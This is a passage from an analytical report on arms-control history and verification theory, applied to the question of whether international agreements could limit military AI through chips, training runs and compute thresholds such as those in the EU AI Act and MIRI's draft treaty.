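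The link between the steps is easy to trace for inspection. The Pentagon set up an On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out the INF Treaty and then gave it the work for START. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspection of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. The decision to make deep cuts has a different explanation, because it came after a change of leadership in Moscow and went far beyond anything in SALT.

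The agreements ended despite the parties' experience with inspection. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 although, by Perkovich's account, Russia was complying with it. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after Russia deployed a banned missile. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. That leaves strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, as the president of the UN General Assembly said in UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

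Perkovich argues that agreements can decay even when the parties meant to keep them, because a later shift in the military balance gives the disadvantaged side an interest in cheating or leaving. Gallagher recalls that President Obama presented New START as the first item on a longer list, but that the difficulty of negotiating and ratifying it turned optimism about deeper cuts into pessimism.

### A ban without inspectors and a limit on battleships

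Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. Britain had already proposed dealing with them separately from chemical weapons, on which talks had stalled. These steps led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

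The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and no Russian leader admitted the truth until Boris Yeltsin did in 1992. Until then, other governments could infer almost nothing about Soviet intentions from the absence of a proven breach, because nobody could have found one.

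Later efforts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention made little progress. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many did not. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose biodefence and commercial secrets without catching violators. The convention did oblige its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, and a chemical weapons ban with inspections opened for signature in 1993. The convention was therefore formally a successful first step towards a larger agreement, but that agreement came 21 years later, and only after the Cold War had ended.

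The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set total tonnages for battleships and aircraft carriers, capped a battleship at 35,000 tons and stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that it also restricted fortified bases in the Pacific, which made it harder for either side to attack across the ocean. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships are hard to hide.

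The navies turned to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on limits for them, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. In this case the first agreement clearly helped to cause the next, because leaving cruiser numbers unlimited created the competition that the second had to stop.

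The second treaty also weakened the politicians who had agreed to it. Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, accepted it over the objections of the naval general staff, and a nationalist shot him in November 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. German and Japanese cheating also undermined the limits. Germany, which had accepted limits in a separate agreement with Britain, announced the *Bismarck* as a 35,000-ton ship but built it more than 6,000 tons heavier.

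### Rules that grew stricter

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) focused on declared facilities, and Iraq exploited this. Its inspectors regularly visited the reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same complex. Inspectors discovered the programme only after the Gulf War, when a UN resolution gave them far wider access.

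Governments strengthened IAEA inspections in two stages, a change Baker credits to the near miss in Iraq. The agency first used powers it already had, such as taking swabs for traces of undeclared nuclear work. It then drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires states to declare more of their nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

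This is strong evidence for a causal link, though the later agreement came from failure rather than from the trust that the theory of sequencing relies on. The earlier system still mattered because by 1991 there was already an agency with trained staff and legal powers that could be strengthened. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable agency when Yeltsin made his admission in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, grew stricter by design. Countries first signed a convention in 1985 that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two years later, they agreed to halve production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, before the end of the century. In 1990, they changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward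 to 1996 for industrial countries.

Members of the Montreal Protocol could move so fast because it separates adjustments from amendments. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Tightening the schedule for a chemical already on the list requires only an adjustment, which a qualified majority can adopt if consensus fails. The adjustment binds every member after six months, without new ratifications. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, which regularly gives members new grounds to act.

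Countries report their own production and consumption, and air sampling provides an independent check. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again after the findings became public.

The Montreal Protocol is the most convincing example of a first agreement making later ones easier. But it also helped that evidence of ozone loss grew much stronger between 1985 and 1988, and that chemical companies found substitutes they could sell. Stopping CFC production also did not leave a country open to attack, so discovering a breach late was far less dangerous than it would be with missiles.

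### A telegraph line and a code for ships

Messages between Washington and Moscow travelled slowly during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link. They first made serious use of it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, to explain their intentions and fleet movements. They added satellite links in the 1970s and fax in the 1980s. Under a 1987 agreement, they also opened separate centres for exchanging notifications.

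The partial test ban came less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, too soon for anyone to have learned much from using the line. Both followed the scare of the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline probably reduced misunderstanding during the 1967 Six-Day War, but nobody can observe how that crisis would have gone without it.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships and aircraft had been harassing one another, sometimes colliding. The agreement forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships, requires captains to signal their manoeuvres and has naval officers meet every year to review complaints. The officers kept the meetings low-key and did not use them to score points in public.

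In 1985, the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than they had been in the 1960s and early 1970s. His statement carries some weight because relations between the two governments had been poor since 1979, so détente cannot explain the whole decline. However, Lehman's own service ran the arrangement. The agreement also did not prevent Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two American ships in the Black Sea in February 1988, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

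The agreement did lead to others of the same kind. A 1973 protocol extended protection to civilian ships, a 1989 agreement covered dangerous encounters between all branches of the two countries' armed forces, and several American allies signed their own versions with Moscow. None of these limited the number of ships.

### Did one step cause the next?

| First step | How states checked it | What followed | Evidence that it caused the next step |
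|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Sensors outside the territory | More underground tests; threshold treaty in 1974 | Weak |
| Threshold test ban, 1974 | Seismology, later on-site measurement | Complete ban in 1996, not in force | Good for monitoring methods, weak for the decision to stop |
| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites | SALT II, never ratified; political backlash | Good for SALT II, weak for the later cuts |
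| INF Treaty, 1987 | On-site inspection | START I and New START; all three have ended | Good for inspection, weak for the cuts |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspection | Soviet violations; chemical ban in 1993 | Weak |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | No inspection | Cruiser limits in 1930; collapse in 1936 | Good, through a gap in the first treaty |
| Early IAEA safeguards | Inspection of declared material | Additional Protocol in 1997 | Good, through failure in Iraq |
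| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | National reports, air sampling | Complete phase-out of CFCs | Good, with help from science and substitutes |
| Hotline, 1963 | Regular test messages | Better links; notification centres | Plausible for communication only |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Annual naval meetings | Wider rules of conduct | Good for conduct, none for weapons |

Some of these links may be weaker than they look, because the same favourable conditions may produce both a small agreement and a large one. Take a hypothetical set of 100 periods of rivalry between states, half of them relaxed and half tense. Rivals sign a small agreement in 40 of the relaxed periods and 10 of the tense ones. A large agreement follows in half of the relaxed periods and a tenth of the tense ones, whether or not a small one came first. Large agreements then follow 21 of the 50 small ones (42%), but only 9 of the 50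 periods without one (18%). Small agreements appear to more than double the chance of a large one, although in this example they have no effect.

Cold War critics said that arms control was possible only when relations were so good that nobody needed it. Perkovich replies that the influence runs both ways, and that seeking restraint can itself improve relations. The critics' claim also does not fit the events of 1963 very well. Fear can lead rivals to negotiate too, and the hotline and the partial test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous crisis of the period.

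The most useful cases are those in which relations changed while an agreement stayed in place. After 1979, the SALT limits and the naval meetings survived, but no larger treaty followed until Moscow had a new leader. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, New START inspections continued for six years but did not lead to a successor treaty. In both periods, the habits and channels of an existing agreement outlasted good relations but were not enough to produce the next agreement.

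The technical systems have been harder to undo than the political commitments. More than 90% of the 337 planned stations and laboratories in the test ban's monitoring network are operating, although the treaty has not entered into force. Russia hosts 32 of them. Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia still runs its stations and sends their data to Vienna, three years after it revoked its ratification (Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*).

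## What makes a dual-use technology controllable, and how does AI compare?

A seismic station can pick up a nuclear test from another continent, so a state can show that it isn't testing without letting anyone into its laboratories. Inspectors have to examine most other military technology up close, and they may learn things that would help their side in a war. Political scientists have used this problem to explain why states have limited some technologies and not others. Their explanation makes AI look hard to control, though some parts of AI are more promising than others.

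### Why do rivals arm when restraint is cheaper?

Rivals who match each other's weapons spend heavily and often end up about where they started. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. If two states can foresee how an arms race would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and save the money. A state would not need to trust its rival if its inspectors could go anywhere in the rival's territory and would notice any breach at once, so fear of cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why states fail to agree.

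Coe and Vaynman think states refuse such thorough inspection because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also help the other side gain a military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out and defended.

In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond by attacking or by arming too. (An appendix by Coe and Vaynman extends the main results to the case where both may arm.) In each period, the first state can pay a cost k to try for a new weapon, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitors discover the attempt with probability τ. An agreement can deter secret arming if

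δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the discount factor from the repeated game, S is what the two sides save by avoiding a race or a war, and G is how much the weapon would improve the cheater's position. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, since an attempt is discovered either when it succeeds or when monitors catch it. The right side is the cheater's expected gain.

Suppose S = 2, G = 10, k = 0.2 and δ = 0.95. If a secret attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors must catch at least 33% of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded. If the chance is 20%, they must catch at least 87%. A technology that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

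Monitoring can also reveal too much. The inspecting state may then prefer to attack, or to arm against the weaknesses it has found, and the inspected state will foresee this. Suppose any access good enough to catch more than half of the attempts would be that dangerous. The two states could then agree to limit the slower technology, but any inspection close enough to work for the faster one would be too dangerous.

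Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting the weapon. If monitors would see a breach immediately, the other side could respond as well as it could have without an agreement, so signing would not weaken it.

States can also avoid the trade-off when satellites and spies can see enough from outside, because the agreement then reveals nothing new. But they can't always avoid it. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman gives the example of an agreement that requires states to reveal where their military bases are. Inspectors need those locations, but an adversary could use them to choose targets.

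### Palaces, empty stores and missile plants

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003. Almost all the obstruction was at sensitive sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. He had reason to fear the inspections, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

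Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq could have let inspectors see everything, and Iraq and the United States would have avoided the war. The recordings are better evidence that Iraq limited inspections to protect the regime than that full access would have prevented the war, because Washington was already trying to remove Saddam.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build in full view, but they never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so a limit on air power would have required inspectors. Allied inspectors in Germany had shown that inspection could work. Britain refused to admit inspectors at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of the Admiralty did not want to expose the "bareness of the cupboard",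 which would have shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

The trade-off eased during the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections of missile-related sites anywhere, at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories, and decided they could not accept this. In the second round, they proposed access to only one production plant, where a sensor would detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

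This last case also raises a problem for the theory. New procedures made inspection safer, but part of the change came from politicians in Moscow who judged the old risks differently. If the severity of the trade-off depends on who assesses it, a government that dislikes an agreement can always say that inspection would be too dangerous. Coe and Vaynman point out that the three rivalries they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

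### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every weapon uses technology that also has civilian uses, so dual use alone can't explain why states have limited warships but not cyber weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It is high when the military version looks different, is made differently or appears in different places, and when converting civilian equipment to military use takes a long time. Integration is how widely a technology is embedded in a state's military and civilian life. Technologies with many uses and low unit costs tend to be highly integrated.

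If distinguishability is low, inspectors need more information to detect cheating. If integration is high, giving them that information does more damage, because the technology is also used in forces and industries that the agreement doesn't cover. Vaynman and Volpe expect most agreements to fail when a technology has both problems, a combination they call the dead zone.

| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
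|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Permissive zone: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Detection problem: nuclear technology, early biological weapons |
| **High integration** | Disclosure problem: warships, aircraft, conventional explosives | Dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

A technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart can still be controllable if inspections reveal little about a country's other defences. Nuclear technology is an example. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks, aircraft or ships. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their civilian nuclear technology, but they did not mention any danger to the rest of their defences. Warships have the opposite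 problem. A shipyard visit could reveal a great deal, but inspectors can recognise a battleship without one.

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, including some that no agreement has limited. They split some technologies into periods because the technology had changed, making 29 cases in all. By their own grading, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral. Five of the 29 cases fall in the dead zone, where states reached only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

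The most persuasive cases are those in which the technology changed but the rivals did not. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both under a proposed missile freeze, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

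Space weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. American analysts in the 1960s were confident they could spot a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear weapon. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators asked for the Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections that could verify a ban might reveal too much about American space systems.

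The evidence is less clear than the grading suggests. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the missile talks to better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress that the rockets had become easier to tell apart. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the case can't show how much each contributed.

The sample also leaves out technologies that can only be a component of a weapon, such as microprocessors, and those that only make other weapons work better. Vaynman and Volpe expect that most of these would fall in the dead zone, but they think states have had little reason to limit them. Much of AI is of this kind, so applying the theory to AI extends it beyond the technologies they tested it on.

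### Where does each layer of AI belong?

Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and an inspector who examined their inner workings might learn about many other military and commercial products. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the stronger claim that states cannot restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because the two are the same technology.

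These judgements treat AI as a single object, but inspectors would look at something more specific, such as a warehouse of chips or a training run. They would need to distinguish military from civilian use only if the rule did. A limit on the size of all training runs, for example, would cover both a commercial chatbot and a military planning system. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the interwar years, when a ban on making any motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a limit on mechanised armies, but would have deprived the economy of cars and lorries.

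| Layer | Can an outsider tell military from civilian use? | What could inspection expose? | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rarely | The size and weak points of the national supply | Dead zone |
| Data centres | The building is visible, but its purpose is not | Commercial, intelligence and military work on one site | Dead zone for purpose, disclosure problem for size |
| Training runs | Rarely, though size leaves physical traces | Training methods and research plans | Disclosure problem, if the rule covers only size |
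| Model weights | Almost never | The developer's most valuable product | Dead zone |
| Uses | Often for weapon hardware, rarely for planning or research | Military plans and software | Disclosure problem to dead zone |

Data centres are large, draw a lot of power and need heavy cooling, so a rival can find many of them without anyone's consent. Checking what happens inside is harder. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power in a crisis and which sites do national security work.

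Better analysis may increase the risk that inspections expose secrets. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out that AI could help a rival combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, hiring records and power use to work out a laboratory's schedule. A state must also consider what future systems could extract from data it hands over today. If it restricts access for this reason, the other country has more reason to doubt its compliance. Opponents of the agreement there can then demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

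Training runs look more promising to control because they come before the finished model. Coe and Vaynman make a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Producing bomb material takes a few large plants and a long time, but turning it into a weapon is a small job that a state can disguise as work on ordinary explosives. A ban on production therefore needs less intrusive inspection than a ban on assembly. Model weights are closer to the assembly stage, because adapting a finished model to military work takes far less data and computing power than training it.

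Some uses of AI are easier to recognise than the models behind them. In 2009, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to place the Aegis missile defence system in the Black Sea, because Aegis would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. Its narrow purpose helped show whom it was meant to stop. Observers could not infer this from a general model inside a command centre, because it could plan either a defence or an attack.

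Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to govern behaviour instead of capabilities. The understanding that Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly reached on human control of military decisions is an example. Such an agreement spares both sides intrusive inspections, but violations are detected late.

### The GPT dilemma two years later

The Aegis example comes from *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), an early attempt to apply Vaynman and Volpe's framework to AI stage by stage. GPT here stands for general-purpose technology. The dilemma is that states will want to use large AI models throughout their economies, but the same models will strengthen their armed forces. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, rated distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for military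 hardware. He expected distinguishability to fall as models became more general.

Several of his more reassuring observations are now out of date. In 2024, he wrote that American companies produced all frontier models, so their rules on acceptable use offered some protection against military misuse. By November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary was warning about Chinese models that attackers used for hacking. The Secretary had an interest in stressing the danger, but an American company's rules don't bind a Chinese developer, or anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

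Hickey also described the military integration of these models as very limited, partly because they were too unreliable for many military settings. The two presidents' discussion of human control of military AI in 2026 suggests that this is no longer true, though their understanding doesn't show how far integration has gone. Hickey hoped that the power and heat of a large training run would help outsiders recognise the development of a frontier model. Those traces remain useful, but Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities without another training run, by using more computing power when they answer.

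All three changes make AI harder to control than it seemed in 2024. Hickey's ranking largely holds, though, because specialised military hardware is still easier to recognise than the software inside it.

### Private owners and copied software

AI also differs from earlier weapons in who owns it. Governments controlled the missiles they agreed to limit, whereas private companies with mostly civilian customers have made many of the recent advances in AI. Hickey contrasts these companies with the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, which at times earned up to 95% of its revenue from the US military and NASA. Governments would sign an AI agreement, but laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers would have to carry out much of it, and each has its own secrets to protect.

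States have agreed to intrusive inspections of private industry before, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though chemical companies pressed for limits during the talks. But the precedent is incomplete, because the convention also lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another's site, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no such inspection has ever taken place.

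Private ownership may ease the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at sites run by civilian firms with no role in national security, in a country where a free press already reports much of what inspectors would see. This advantage disappears if a company uses the same data centre to train commercial models and serve the armed forces. The advantage is also smaller for a state that keeps more of its economy secret, so the two sides might value the same inspection differently.

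AI is also harder to verify than missiles because software can be replaced and copied. An inspector who watches workers cut up a missile knows that it is gone, but one who examines a drone's software learns only what it was running that day, since the operator can install another model after the visit. For this reason, Hickey considers it difficult to confirm that a state uses a particular model in a weapon. Deleting a set of weights doesn't show that the model is gone either, since somebody may have kept a copy.

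Negotiators can respond by monitoring training while it is under way, or by limiting something harder to copy than software, such as the number and range of drones. Monitoring has to be fast. Daley warns that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Limits on hardware do not cover cyber attacks, which need no special military equipment.

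### No test to detect

Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, but a model can acquire a dangerous skill without any event they could observe. Even its developer may not know of the skill until someone tests for it, and armed forces usually test in secret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts check against objective standards. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models do not yet have a method whose results all experts would accept as conclusive.

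The history of test bans reduces this contrast but does not remove it. Seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and American experts later spent years disputing the size of Soviet explosions. Daley points out that the numbers of yearly inspections Moscow and Washington proposed came from each government's decision about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not from scientific instruments. Governments would have to make the same decision about a limit on training runs, which also leave physical traces. The remaining difficulty is that a large run shows only that a capable model may be on its way, while a nuclear test shows that a bomb works.

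### What if one side expects to win?

Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. A state that expects a lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly has no such reason to hold back. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such a state would also have a very large G, so deterring it from cheating would require much closer monitoring. Even an agreement that only requires notice of large training runs would disadvantage the leader by giving its rival time to react.

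Not every agreement has required rough equality. In the 1920s Japan accepted a smaller navy than Britain's or the United States', although it later abandoned the limits. Vaynman and Volpe accept that parity may matter, and observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. But they expect technology to matter even between equals, so parity would help more with missiles than with cyber weapons.

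Daley replies that the comparison with arms control is "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can learn from the history of arms control how to weigh the value of access against the secrets it reveals, even if AI rivals never accept parity. He concedes that no method of verification can create a shared interest in restraint. He thinks an agreement to give warning is most plausible while neither side can be sure that a lead will last. A government with that doubt might accept some monitoring of its own training runs to avoid being surprised by the other side's.

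Another reply is that winning the race might not be safe for the winner. If a developer lost control of a very capable system, the harm could reach its own country as well as its rival. Suppose a leading state values a monopoly at 10, mutual restraint at 4, and losing control at −50. If racing leads to a loss of control with probability r and to a monopoly otherwise, and restraint removes that danger, the expected value of racing is 10 − 60r. Restraint is then better whenever r is above 10%.

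This argument holds without parity, but only if the leader believes in the danger. A government that puts the risk at 5% would value racing at 7 and keep racing, even if its rival put the risk at 20%. Hickey wrote in 2024 that Washington and Beijing had not yet agreed on which risks from these models they shared.

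## Can an agreement limit computing power?

States that disagree about which AI models are dangerous may still agree on how much computing power goes into training them. Most treaty proposals for advanced AI therefore rely on a compute threshold, a limit or trigger set in FLOP or in chips, above which the agreement's duties apply. Such a threshold is easier to write down than any other limit on AI, but keeping it meaningful for more than a year or two is harder.

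### Why negotiators look at chips

Someone has to manufacture an AI chip, ship it, house it and supply it with power, and each step leaves records. Algorithms and training data leave far fewer records, because anyone can copy them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research institute Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them.

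Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms produce that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore start counting new chips at a handful of factories, although China is building its own supply chain.

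Negotiators care about what a model can do, and computing power is a proxy for that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer does know roughly how many operations a training run will take, so a rule on computing power can apply before the model exists.

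### Counting a training run

The size of a training run, measured in operations, is calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The six consists of two operations per parameter to predict a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for these the formula should count only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters may have only 100 billion active ones.

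Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If two states had agreed to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP, this run would be exempt, even if the developer added 1.6 trillion tokens. If the model had a trillion parameters in total, a rival who saw only the size of the model file might estimate 9 × 10^25 FLOP and suspect a violation.

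The parties also have to agree on what counts as an operation, because chips can do more operations in the same time when they use less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

### Lines that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A general-purpose model above the threshold counts as having "high impact capabilities" and therefore as posing a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but may still train and sell it. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

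Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The computing threshold, however, is outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) noted in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

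California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York has passed a similar law with the same threshold.

None of these laws limits the size of a training run. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing regimes, finds that all of them attach their duties to training compute and none to the compute a model uses when it runs.

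### MIRI's draft treaty

The fullest design for an international limit is the one by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their draft is much stricter than any existing law:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
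| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Training runs in the middle band, which Scher and colleagues call "monitored", in effect need a licence that either the United States or China can refuse. The developer must disclose its code, training data and expected FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques from an approved list. A technical body can grant exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and these can allow runs above 10^24 FLOP.

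The ban would apply to training runs that developers already carry out. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. People could keep running those models, since the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

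A rule on hardware supports the limits on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a banned run on an undeclared cluster just under the limit would be very slow.

The United States and China would form the executive council, and other states would join under it. Non-members would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to sign. Taiwan is an awkward case because its factories are indispensable and its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

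The head of the technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and any council member could veto it. This is a weakness if a given amount of compute becomes more dangerous every year, because a country that wanted a looser treaty could block each reduction. The Montreal Protocol's members can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a qualified majority, but the United States and China are unlikely to let anyone outvote them. They could instead agree in advance to lower the limit every year unless both vote to stop, so that neither could block the reductions alone.

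Other proposals set different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four drafts with FLOP limits, whose bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. All four are meant to prevent a catastrophe, so the thousandfold spread shows how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. The two drafts with the highest limits, Andrea Miotti's *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, require a licence from 10^25 FLOP. They also cap the speed of computing, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second. At the lower speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, so the speed cap would usually constrain developers before the ban did.

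Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Anyone following that plan would have to expect the final treaty's numbers to be very different by the time states reached it.

### How fast does a fixed limit wear out?

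Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less compute. If the compute they need falls by a factor of g each year, a cut in permitted compute by a factor of k loses its effect after

12 × ln k / ln g months

For a tenfold cut, this gives about 25 months if g is 3 and about 7 months if g is 60. Both values of g come from serious attempts to measure the same trend.

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes it as the standard estimate, but points out that it covers only 2012 to 2023 and concentrates on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out most of the later work that makes a model follow instructions or reason.

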